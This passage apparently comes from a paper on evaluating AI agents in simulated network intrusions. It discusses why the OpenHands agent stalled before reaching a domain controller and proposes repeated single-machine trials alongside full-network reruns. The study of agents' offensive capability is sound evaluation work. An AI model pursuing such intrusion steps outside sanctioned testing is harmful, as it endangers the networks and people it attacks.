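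The two kinds of test work best together, with the network run used to choose what to test narrowly. Tung and colleagues blame OpenHands' stall partly on its habit of exploring before strengthening an unstable connection, but their evidence is only three runs. They could place an agent on a single machine with the same kind of unstable connection and count how often it strengthens the connection before exploring. At ten minutes an attempt, 100 attempts would take about 17 hours and estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. To learn whether a better connection would have let OpenHands reach the domain controller, they would have to fix the problem and rerun the agent on the whole network.
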